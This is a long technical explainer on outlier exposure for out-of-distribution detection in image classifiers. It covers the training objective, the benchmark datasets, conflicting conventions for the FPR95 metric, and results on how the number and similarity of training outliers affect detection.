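# How the number and semantic distance of training outliers affect outlier exposure

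## What is outlier exposure, and how are the number and distance of outliers measured?

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a machine-learning model to flag inputs unlike anything it has learned to recognise. The model trains on its ordinary data and on extra examples, called outliers, that belong to none of its classes. The training objective penalises confident answers on the outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and tested it on image and text models. They hoped the effect would carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar input. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles, trained with web photographs of furniture and fruit as outliers, would also give low confidence to a picture of a house number. How well this works depends on how many outliers there are, what they show and how much they resemble the classes.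 Researchers use "how many" and "how much they resemble" in several senses, so two experiments on the size of an outlier set can be about different things.

In-distribution (ID) data comes from the classes the model learns to recognise, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from none of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, defines an image as OOD if its label is not among the training labels, so a badly blurred cat is still ID if cat is a training class. Auxiliary outliers are the extra OOD examples used in training, and test anomalies are the OOD examples used afterwards to measure the detector. Researchers try to keep the two apart because a detector that recognises only the outliers it trained on would be of little use.

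### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never seen

An image classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities add up to one across the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences. With ten classes, a logit that is 2 higher than nine equal logits gets a probability of 45%, and one that is 5 higher gets 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%.

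Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the architecture of a large family of networks makes them highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU network (one whose units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an input is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit and the top probability approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in that outer region.

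Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but they measured a milder form of the problem within the allowed range. A network trained on ten classes of small photographs had an average top probability of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability comes to dominate the others as an input moves away from the data. This guarantee applies to inputs that are geometrically far from the data, which a photograph of an unfamiliar animal may not be.

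The top probability can still serve as a detector because detection depends on how it ranks inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel called this baseline the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The rule is to accept the classifier's answer when the top probability is above a chosen threshold and abstain otherwise, perhaps handing the input to a person. *Igeood* (2022) gives this rule in formal notation. The digit classifier that gave noise a top probability of 91% mostly gave real digits higher ones, so its ranking was good even though the 91% was misleading. Raising the threshold catches more anomalies but also rejects more ordinary images.

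### The training objective

OE widens the gap between the two groups by training the network to be unsure about the outliers. For a classifier with *k* classes that gives class *c* the probability *f_c(x)*, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\right]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss on ID images. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, averaged over the auxiliary outliers. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. It was set to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, so that classification accuracy hardly changed.

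With ten classes, the outlier term reaches its minimum of −log(0.1), or 2.30, when the network gives an outlier 10% for every class. If the network gives one class 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other nine, the term rises to 6.12, nearly all of it from the nine tiny probabilities. The derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of classes. Training therefore lowers the 99% class's logit sharply, raises the other nine slightly, and stops changing them once all the probabilities are equal. The term doesn't require a label for the outlier, so unsorted web images can be used.

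Some tests have only one known class, so a uniform distribution over classes is meaningless and the outlier loss takes a different form. In a one-vs-rest benchmark, researchers treat one class of a dataset (cats, say) as normal and all its other classes as anomalies. A binary classifier (BCE) learns any features that separate normal images from outliers. A hypersphere classifier (HSC) also pulls normal images towards a single point in its feature space. With pulling alone, a model can satisfy the loss by mapping every input to that point. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an earlier method that only pulls does this when trained for long enough. Outliers prevent this because the loss pushes them away from the point.

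### The datasets

A handful of image collections recur throughout this research, some as training classes, some as outliers, and several as both.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels; ten classes of animals and vehicles | Training classes; test anomalies for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same number and size of images; 100 classes | Training classes; test anomalies or outliers for CIFAR-10 |
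| SVHN | Over 600,000 small photographs of house-number digits | Training classes; test anomalies for CIFAR |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 classes of the ImageNet photo collection at 64 by 64 pixels; 100,000 training images | Training classes |
| ImageNet-22K | Photographs from about 22,000 classes | Auxiliary outliers for larger images |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | About 79 million 32 by 32 images scraped from the web | Auxiliary outliers for CIFAR and SVHN |

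CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but they are closely related, with trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, for example. Both are hand-labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from that pool before using it. A pool like this can still be contaminated by other pictures of cats and trucks.

The pool is no longer officially available. Its creators had automatically collected images for nouns from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, and some of those nouns were slurs. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits the discovery to Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin. MIT withdrew the collection that summer and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), the creators explained that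 the images were too numerous and too small to check by eye. Researchers who honour the request cannot rerun the 2018 experiments on the original data. Much later work on CIFAR used a smaller subset called 300K Random Images.

### AUROC, and two opposite meanings of FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal example. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel show that it stays the same whether the anomalies or the normal examples are called "positive".

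FPR95 does not have that property. It is the false positive rate at the threshold that correctly identifies 95% of the positives, and researchers disagree about which group is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues count anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal images falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Others count normal images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, traced both definitions through the literature and found papers that cite one another but switch definitions without saying so. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) does note the reversal. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still treats normal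 images as positive.

The two ways of computing FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose a detector separates 80% of anomalies perfectly from normal images but cannot distinguish the other 20% from normal images at all, which gives it an AUROC of 90%. If the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies, the detector must catch three quarters of the indistinguishable group, so it also flags 75% of normal images and its FPR95 is 75%. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector also accepts 95% of the indistinguishable group, or 19% of all anomalies, so its FPR95 is 19%.

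For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of textures, Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.4% and an FPR95 of 42.8% for the MSP baseline. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which according to Becktor and colleagues follows the other convention, lists 88.5% and 59.3% for the same baseline and datasets. The AUROCs are almost identical, so most of the gap in FPR95 probably comes from the different definitions. FPR95 figures are comparable only within one convention, and where the convention is unclear, AUROC is safer to compare.

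### What the 2018 experiments found

For the small-image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide Residual Network, a standard image classifier at the time, as usual and then fine-tuned it for ten epochs with the OE objective. They tested each network on eight or nine sets of anomalies, some photographic and some artificial, and averaged the results over ten runs. FPR95 below is the share of normal images falsely flagged as anomalies.

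| Training classes | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, with OE | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |

These gains are large for a procedure that takes little compute, and training with outliers from the start did even better on CIFAR-10, lowering FPR95 to 6.15% and slightly reducing classification error. But the averages don't show that OE helped least with the anomalies that most resembled the training data. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 fell from 54.3% to 12.1% on Gaussian noise, but only from 64.9% to 62.1% on CIFAR-10 images. For a classifier of 365 scene types tested on 69 other scene types, FPR95 did not improve (87.3% before, 87.5% after).

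The 2018 figures are also dated. The networks are small by present standards, and later methods have beaten plain OE on the same benchmarks. For example, fine-tuning with an energy score, a different summary of the logits, reached an FPR95 of 5.3% on the textures test, compared with 12.9% for OE, with normal images counted as positive in both cases. The OE objective remains relevant, as do the questions Hendrycks and colleagues raised about which outliers to train on.

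### What "size" can mean

Pool size is the number of images available to draw from, which is about 79 million for 80 Million Tiny Images. The number of images used in training is usually far smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned only briefly, so they often used around 1% of the pool, roughly 800,000 images, and they report a negligible loss in detection when they cut this to 50,000. Researchers have since trained useful detectors with a single outlier image.

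Variety, meaning the number of distinct kinds of content, is a separate measure. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10, 30 and then 50 classes of CIFAR-100. AUPR, a relative of AUROC that accounts for how rare anomalies are, rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. They concluded that diversity matters as well as size. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If they used all the images from each class, the number of images rose fivefold along with the variety. A better argument comes from comparing two of their other results. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, from ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, whereas 50,000 images from the web pool were nearly as good as the much larger draw. These two sets have the same number of images but differ in variety,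 though they also differ in how close they are to the training classes.

### Distance between what and what?

In OE, "near" and "far" can refer to the distance between any two of three groups of data: the training classes, the auxiliary outliers, and the test anomalies. Experimenters can control the distance from the outliers to the training classes by choosing what goes into the auxiliary set. The distance from the test anomalies to the training classes largely determines how hard the test is. For example, CIFAR-100 images are harder for a CIFAR-10 classifier to detect as anomalies than Gaussian noise is. The distance from the outliers to the test anomalies reflects how closely the training resembled the test.

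The three distances are hard to vary independently. If an experimenter replaces a far outlier set with a near one and keeps a near test set such as CIFAR-100, the outliers move closer to the training classes and, most likely, to the test anomalies as well. Either change could explain an improvement in detection. The experimenter can separate the two effects only by testing on several sets of anomalies, including some unlike the new outliers.

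In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) separate perceptual similarity (how alike two images look) from semantic similarity (how alike the things they depict are). They call a set "shifted" if it looks different from the training data but shows the same classes, as a sketch of a dog does for a classifier of dog photographs. A near OOD set looks like the training data but shows something else, and a far OOD set differs in both respects. In this scheme, semantic dissimilarity mostly means not being one of the training classes, so a pickup truck and an apple are equally outside CIFAR-10, though most people would call the truck much nearer.

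### Three ways to put a number on it

A class taxonomy can measure that difference. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, which arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so one can count the steps from "pickup truck" to "truck" and compare them with the steps from "apple" to "truck". This measure does not depend on a neural network, but it needs reliable labels, which web-scraped images lack (CIFAR-10's creators had to relabel the images they took from the tiny-images pool). It also ignores appearance, and it cannot be applied to noise or abstract patterns, which have no place in the hierarchy.

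Feature distance compares images through the internal activations of a pre-trained network. Mukhoti and colleagues use a measure called LPIPS, which sums the squared differences between two images' activations layer by layer and tracks human judgements of similarity well. Distances between raw pixels are a poor substitute because, as Salehi and colleagues observe, an example can be close to the others in pixel space and far from them in a learned representation. Whole datasets can be compared with statistics such as the energy distance, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines as twice the average distance between members of different sets, minus the average distance within each set. All of these measures depend on the chosen representation, so another network may rank the same outlier sets differently. A single number for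 a dataset also doesn't show how much distance varies within it, and a web scrape contains both near and far images.

The easiest measure to compute is the detector's own score. An outlier that the classifier labels with high confidence counts as near, and a dataset that is hard to detect counts as near OOD. Mukhoti and colleagues use a more careful version for semantic similarity, training several networks and computing how much their predictions disagree on an image. They also object that people commonly use "near OOD" to mean a difficult test, without a measure of distance that is independent of the model. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images was 75.4% with the 2018 baseline, and they cite around 96% for a Vision Transformer, a newer and much stronger network. The images were the same, but the score would place the two datasets much farther apart with the newer network.

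The model's score can also rank outliers in an order that people probably wouldn't choose. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs, lower than on house numbers or smoothed noise. It was most confident on the noise, so by this measure noise was the nearest of the three. Experimenters who pick "hard" outliers by the model's score are selecting for this kind of nearness, which may have little to do with content.

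## How well can a detector do with one to a few hundred outliers?

A few hundred random photographs are enough to train a detector that does well on the standard one-vs-rest image tests. A single outlier can also help, but a badly chosen one leaves the detector worse than guessing. Most of the evidence comes from *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), which varied the size of the outlier set from one image to the most that training could use. The paper compared the binary classifier (BCE) with the hypersphere classifier (HSC) throughout, because in theory they should behave very differently when outliers are scarce.

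### How BCE and HSC define "normal"

Both detectors pass an image through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, the feature vector $z$. Both then convert $z$ into a probability $l(z)$ that the image is normal, and minimise the same cross-entropy loss over $n$ training images:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i\log l(z_i)+(1-y_i)\log\left(1-l(z_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a normal image and 0 for an outlier, so each image contributes only one of the two terms. The detectors differ in the function $l$.

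BCE passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs a probability between 0 and 1. The points where the probability is one half form a flat boundary, and everything on one side counts as normal, however far away it is. BCE therefore confidently labels an unfamiliar image normal if it lies far from the boundary on that side, even if it is also far from any real normal image.

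HSC models the probability that an image is normal as $l(z)=\exp(-\|z\|^2)$, where $\|z\|$ is the distance of the image's feature vector from the origin. This probability is 1 at the origin and falls in every direction. The loss for a normal image is $\|z\|^2$, so training pulls normal images towards the origin. The loss for an outlier is $-\log(1-\exp(-\|z\|^2))$, which is 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.46 at 1 and 0.02 at 4, so training pushes an outlier away strongly when it is near the origin and hardly at all when it is far away. The anomaly score is the squared distance, so HSC can flag an image that lands far from the origin in a direction where there were no training outliers.

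Without outliers, only the inward pull remains, and HSC becomes an older detector called Deep SVDD. With a handful of outliers, HSC is therefore Deep SVDD with some extra information. BCE does not reduce to a working detector in this way, because without outliers it can bring its loss close to zero by classifying every image as normal. Liznerski and colleagues replaced HSC's squared distance with $\sqrt{\|z\|^2+1}-1$, which grows more slowly for distant points. On CIFAR-10 this raised HSC's AUROC from 94.5% to 96.1%.

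### Why theory expected BCE to fail

Anomaly detection traditionally means finding the region where normal data is dense and calling everything outside it anomalous. Liznerski and colleagues credit Steinwart, Hush and Scovel with the observation that this is equivalent to classifying normal data against noise spread evenly over the whole input space. The equivalence is of little practical use for images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each in half already divides the space into 2 to the power of 3,072 cells, far more than any set of outliers could fill.

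A plain classifier can go badly wrong in regions that the training outliers don't cover. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a medical example. The ideal classifier compares how common a reading is among normal patients with how common it is among known sick patients. If all the known sick patients have high blood pressure, a very low reading is rare among normal patients but even rarer among the known sick patients, so the classifier labels it normal.

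Suppose blood pressure runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and a certain low reading has a density of 0.01 among normal patients and 0.0001 among the known sick, a ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of "normal". Lau and colleagues propose adding artificial anomalies drawn evenly from the whole scale, with density 1. If these make up half of the anomaly class, its density at the low reading rises to about 0.5, the ratio drops to 0.02, and the classifier flags the patient. They also prove that when a classifier is trained only on known anomalies, its target may be one that no continuous function can match. This happens when the normal and anomalous regions touch without overlapping, so the correct answer jumps at the border.

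Liznerski and colleagues illustrate the same concern with points on a plane. When the training outliers surround the normal points, BCE and HSC both find a sensible normal region. When the outliers cluster in one place, BCE's normal region extends into areas with no training data, while HSC still draws a closed region around the normal points. A few random photographs are a sparse, clustered sample of all possible images, so BCE should do badly when they are its only training outliers.

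### From one outlier to a million

Liznerski and colleagues trained a separate one-vs-rest detector for each class of a dataset and averaged the AUROCs. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet-30 (30 ImageNet classes such as acorn, airliner and banjo), CUB (200 bird species), Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits). The outliers came from other collections, such as the tiny-images pool without its CIFAR images and ImageNet-22K without the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes.

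Every training batch held as many outliers as normal images, usually 128 of each. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and training ran for 200 epochs, so a detector could see at most about a million different outliers, even when drawing from the whole pool of 79 million. CUB has only 30 training images per species, which caps the useful number of outliers at 4,500.

A CIFAR-10 detector trained with eight outliers saw each one about 125,000 times, but rarely in exactly the same form, because training randomly cropped and flipped each image, shifted its colours and added noise. The same group (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues) pointed out in an earlier paper, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), that these random changes give even a set of one image some variety.

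With the largest outlier sets, the two losses came out almost level. Deep SVDD, in the third column, uses no outliers.

| Normal classes | Source of outliers | Deep SVDD | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 64.8% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-22K | 61.1% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| CUB | ImageNet-22K | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 in grey | 86.3% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
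| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 95.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

(The MNIST figure for Deep SVDD is the average of the ten per-class results. The paper's summary table gives 97.6%, which would make the gain from outliers smaller.)

With very few outliers, HSC was ahead on all three photographic benchmarks, as the theory predicts, but BCE overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet-30 and CUB. With around 256 random outliers, BCE also beat the best earlier result on ImageNet-30, the 91.6% scored by CSI, which uses no outliers and learns from altered copies of the normal images. A sample of 256 photographs covers only a tiny fraction of everything that is not an airliner, so something about photographs makes the theory's worst case rare.

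BCE's AUC passes 91.6% at 256 outliers and reaches 97.7% with the largest set. Over that range, the share of anomaly–normal pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order falls from a little over 8% to 2.3%. A few hundred outliers were enough to beat earlier methods, but a good part of the improvement came from adding more.

Ruff and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as a preprint in 2020, put the number of outliers needed on ImageNet-30 at 64. Their paper and the one by Liznerski and colleagues describe the same networks and training and report the same final AUROCs for BCE and HSC. Their estimates probably differ because the best competing result changed. The earlier paper lists a previous best of 85.7%, from a method that also used outliers, and does not include CSI's 91.6%. It also calls BCE with 128 outliers competitive on CIFAR-10, where the best outlier-free method it lists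 reached 90.1%. CSI later reached 94.3% there, and Liznerski and colleagues make their claim about a few hundred outliers only for ImageNet. Whether a given number of outliers is enough therefore depends on the best competing method at the time as much as on the outliers.

The training recipe can matter more than the number of outliers. An earlier group reported only 56.1% on ImageNet-30 for a classifier trained with the focal loss, a version of BCE that gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. Liznerski and colleagues got 97.5% with the same loss and outlier source. They could not check the earlier code, but Ruff and colleagues suggest that the earlier group may not have balanced normal images and outliers within each batch.

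### The best and the worst single outlier

With only one outlier, the result depends heavily on which image it is. To measure how much, Liznerski and colleagues searched the pools for the most and least helpful images. Training a network for every candidate was infeasible, so they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly discards weak candidates and tries variations on strong ones.

The search for the best outlier for one class begins with 64 random images. For each image, the algorithm trains a detector from scratch on all the normal images plus that single outlier, and records the AUROC on the test set. It then fills each of 64 places in the next generation with the best of three randomly picked candidates. Each survivor has a 55% chance of mutating. To mutate one, the algorithm draws 10,000 random images from the pool, keeps the 50 closest to the survivor pixel by pixel, and replaces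 the survivor with one of those at random. Occasionally it replaces a pair of survivors with images that are close to both. This cycle runs 50 times. The search for the worst outlier works the same way with the selection reversed.

One search therefore needs about 3,300 evaluations, each based on two training runs. To make this feasible, the researchers cut training to 30 epochs and dropped all random image augmentation on CIFAR-10 and all but cropping on ImageNet. They also ran the search for only ten of the 30 ImageNet classes, though they tested against all 30.

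| Single outlier | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best found | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst found | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, best found | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, worst found | 39.2% | 26.3% |

Deep SVDD averages 59.7% on the same ten ImageNet classes, so HSC gains roughly 20 points from the best single outlier, about as much as from 32 random outliers. But 79.3% is still well below CSI's score without any outliers, and it comes from HSC, although the paper concludes that one well-chosen outlier is enough for a standard classifier to perform competitively.

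The search chose these images by their AUROC on the test anomalies, so nobody could find them this way in practice. Picking the top result from thousands of noisy evaluations also tends to overstate how good that image is. But the search did not always find the best image. Trying many random images produced better single outliers for BCE on ImageNet, with an average of 77.8%. The numbers give only a rough idea of how much one image can change a detector's performance.

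The worst outliers matter more when few are available. At an AUROC of 26.3%, the detector scores a normal image as more anomalous than an actual anomaly about three times in four. For the dragonfly class, BCE's AUROC was 13.6% with the worst outlier and 84.8% with the best. HSC's range was narrower on both datasets, and its worst results were better than BCE's. One would expect this if the inward pull gives HSC a model of normality that a single misleading image can't entirely override.

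The best outliers also differed between the two losses. For ships, HSC's were all brownish outdoor photographs, whereas BCE's ranged from greenery to stylised lettering to a picture that was mostly sky. Images with colour patterns like those of the normal class were more common among the worst outliers. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that outliers near the normal data may be less useful when there are few of them, although earlier work found near outliers helpful.

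"Near" here means similar in colour to the training class, so a blue-grey photograph of something unrelated to ships would count as near, and a brown ship would not. The finding is based on looking at the selected pictures rather than measuring colour distance, but it is plausible. If the one outlier shares the normal class's colours, the network has to separate them by some other peculiarity of that photograph, which most anomalies may not share.

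### Why one photograph can teach so much

Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs are informative because they contain structure at many scales, from overall colour and layout to fine texture, so each one would provide many examples of what normal images don't look like. To test this, they blurred the outliers by increasing amounts, which removes the fine detail first, and trained with 64 outliers on ImageNet-30 and 128 on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell quickly even with slight blurring, and HSC overtook BCE when the blurring was strong enough.

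The drop in AUROC has another possible explanation. Only the training outliers were blurry, so a network could tell them from normal images by sharpness alone and learn nothing about content. Such a network would classify the sharp test anomalies as normal, which would lower AUROC whether or not fine detail makes outliers useful.

A later experiment avoids the problem by filtering both the training and test images. Liznerski and colleagues repeated the single-outlier search on CIFAR-10 after removing nearly all the detail from the images, keeping 16 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel. With the best single outlier, HSC still scored 77.5%, almost the same as with intact images, and BCE scored 68.5%. When they removed the coarse structure and kept the detail, HSC fell to 68.8%. So on small images, one good outlier seems to help HSC mostly through broad colour and layout,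 which fits the brownish pictures that worked for ships. On the ImageNet classes, neither filter lowered HSC's score by more than about four points, and BCE did better with fine detail than with coarse structure. The search used one outlier and the blurring test used 64 or 128, so fine detail may still become important as the number of outliers grows.

### Where a few outliers are not enough

A one-vs-rest test is easier in one respect, because all the normal images show the same kind of thing. Liznerski and colleagues also ran a leave-one-class-out test, in which one class is the anomaly and all the others are normal. On CIFAR-10, a detector might have to accept nine classes, including birds, trucks and frogs, and reject only aeroplanes. Their curves show that both losses need more outliers to perform well in this test than in the one-vs-rest test.

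Even the largest outlier sets gave lower scores in this test. On CIFAR-10, BCE reached 86.6% and HSC 84.8%, about ten points below their one-vs-rest results. On ImageNet-30 they reached 88.2% and 88.3%. Deep SVDD scored 49.7% on ImageNet-30, which is chance level, and only 52.2% on CIFAR-10, so almost everything BCE and HSC learned came from the outliers. Results also varied with the class left out. On CIFAR-10, BCE detected ships with an AUROC of 92.0% but deer with only 77.0%, perhaps because horses and dogs were among the normal classes.

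Liznerski and colleagues describe BCE as the best method on this benchmark too. Among networks trained from scratch, BCE was best on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-30 it scored lowest of four losses that use outliers, all of which scored between 88.2% and 88.8%. With only two runs per class, the ImageNet-30 ranking is weak evidence that any of the four is better than the others.

It is also uncertain how many more outliers leave-one-class-out detection needs than one-vs-rest. For the leave-one-class-out curves, the researchers used the shortened training from the single-outlier search, with 30 epochs and few or no random alterations of the images. Those alterations make a small outlier set more varied, so dropping them probably hurts most when outliers are few. Part of the difference from the one-vs-rest curves could therefore come from the training recipe. But leave-one-class-out also seems harder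 with the largest outlier sets, which don't have this problem.

On the small grey images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, HSC did about as well with one outlier as with thousands, while BCE needed a large number to become competitive, as classically expected. Older methods that use no outliers already work well on this kind of data, and adding outliers helps them little. Ruff and colleagues attribute the difference from photographs to the lack of structure at several scales in digits and letters. MNIST was also the only dataset where blurring the outliers did HSC little harm, and HSC beat BCE there at every level of blur.

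On close-ups of texture and on factory defects, adding more random photographs made little difference, because they carry little information about defects such as a scratched bottle or a bent screw. The variety of the outliers mattered less than one might expect, since even a single class of outliers gave fairly good results on CIFAR-10. All of these networks are small and trained from scratch, and a large pre-trained model can beat most of them without any training outliers.

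Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, built a text detector on top of a frozen language model that summarises news articles. Like HSC, the detector works without outliers and treats the probability that a text is normal as the exponential of minus a squared distance. They compared it with a binary classifier and two other methods, using between 0 and 10,000 passages of general web text as outliers. Its AUROC rose with the number of outliers and stayed above the binary classifier's throughout, so there was no early crossover like the one on photographs. The loss may not be the reason, because the detector also combines the words of a text into one score in a better way, and it starts from an average AUROC of 98.9% without any outliers.

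### Why a classifier of many classes may need more

The one-vs-rest results are weak evidence of how many outliers a classifier with ten or a hundred classes needs. The leave-one-class-out test is closer to this situation because its normal data has several clusters, but its detectors ignore the class labels. Liznerski and colleagues note that detectors that ignore labels usually do worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs to a classifier than methods that use them.

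A classifier also starts from a stronger position than a one-vs-rest detector. The CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and colleagues had an average AUROC of 89.3% before it saw any outliers, while Deep SVDD reached 64.8% on the one-vs-rest version of CIFAR-10. A trained classifier may already have learned much of what a one-vs-rest detector learns from its first few outliers. The distinctions it still has to learn may be harder, such as telling CIFAR-10's trucks from the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

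A BCE detector also learns differently from a ten-class classifier. Its only task is to separate the normal class from the outliers, so all its features come from that contrast, whereas the classifier forms its features by telling its classes apart. The classifier could, in principle, learn to be unsure about eight particular photographs without changing its answers to anything else. One-vs-rest tests can't show whether networks do this with so few outliers. Even the reduced set of 50,000 images that Hendrycks and colleagues tried is nearly 200 times as large as the 256 that sufficed on ImageNet-30.

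Finally, the same outlier can have opposite effects in the two settings. If the normal class is ships, a cat photograph left in the tiny-images pool gives the detector an example of the anomalies it will be tested on. If the network classifies all ten classes, the same photograph is a mislabelled example of a class it should recognise. Such pictures are probably too rare in a random sample of a few hundred images to explain the one-vs-rest results, but they make the one-vs-rest test slightly easier, and that advantage does not carry over to the ten-class setting.

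## What do thousands or millions of outliers add?

For classifiers with ten or a hundred classes, the first thousand outliers bring most of the benefit. Each tenfold increase after that brings a smaller but fairly steady gain, at least up to 50,000. The case for using millions is weak because experiments that compare very large pools with smaller ones also change what the images show, and both the choice of images and the training recipe can matter more than the number of images.

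### How much of the pool does the network see?

The size of an outlier pool matters only up to the number of images that training draws from it. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs, so on CIFAR the network saw 500,000 normal images. They drew about 800,000 pictures from the tiny-images pool, or about 1.6 outliers per normal image if that figure describes the CIFAR runs. A pool a tenth of the size would have supplied almost as many different pictures. With the smaller set of 50,000, the network saw each outlier about 16 times instead of once, and this repetition caused a drop in performance that they call negligible, without giving figures.

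The ratio of outliers to normal images in each batch can be set separately from the size of the outlier pool. The OE objective averages the loss over the outliers in the batch and multiplies that average by λ, so doubling the outliers in a batch makes the average less noisy but does not double their influence. Shrinking the pool while keeping the ratio fixed tests how much repetition hurts. If the ratio falls with the pool, the experiment also tests how well the network learns from noisier batches.

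### From 1,000 to 50,000 outliers

The most detailed figures on pool size come from Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*. They fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for ten epochs, using photographs from Tiny ImageNet as outliers. Each batch had 128 normal images and 128 outliers. The test anomalies were textures and four sets of scene photographs. Their FPR95 counts normal images as positive, so it is the share of anomalies wrongly accepted as normal.

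The DivOE paper compares plain OE with four variants. NTOM and POEM select outliers that are hard for the model to reject. MixOE blends outliers with normal images. DivOE alters half of the outliers in each batch to make them harder to reject.

| FPR95 | CIFAR-10, 50,000 outliers | 5,000 | 1,000 | CIFAR-100, 50,000 outliers | 5,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 12.6% | 15.2% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 33.6% | 38.4% |
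| NTOM | 19.8% | 28.9% | 31.9% | 29.2% | 33.2% | 38.1% |
| POEM | 20.2% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 27.2% | 33.3% | 37.7% |
| MixOE | 14.3% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 35.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| DivOE | 12.0% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 26.3% | 32.8% | 36.7% |

Without outliers, MSP had an FPR95 of 52.2% on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on CIFAR-100. So 1,000 outliers, one for every 50 normal training images, gave plain OE about 90% of the improvement from 50,000 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 78% on CIFAR-100.

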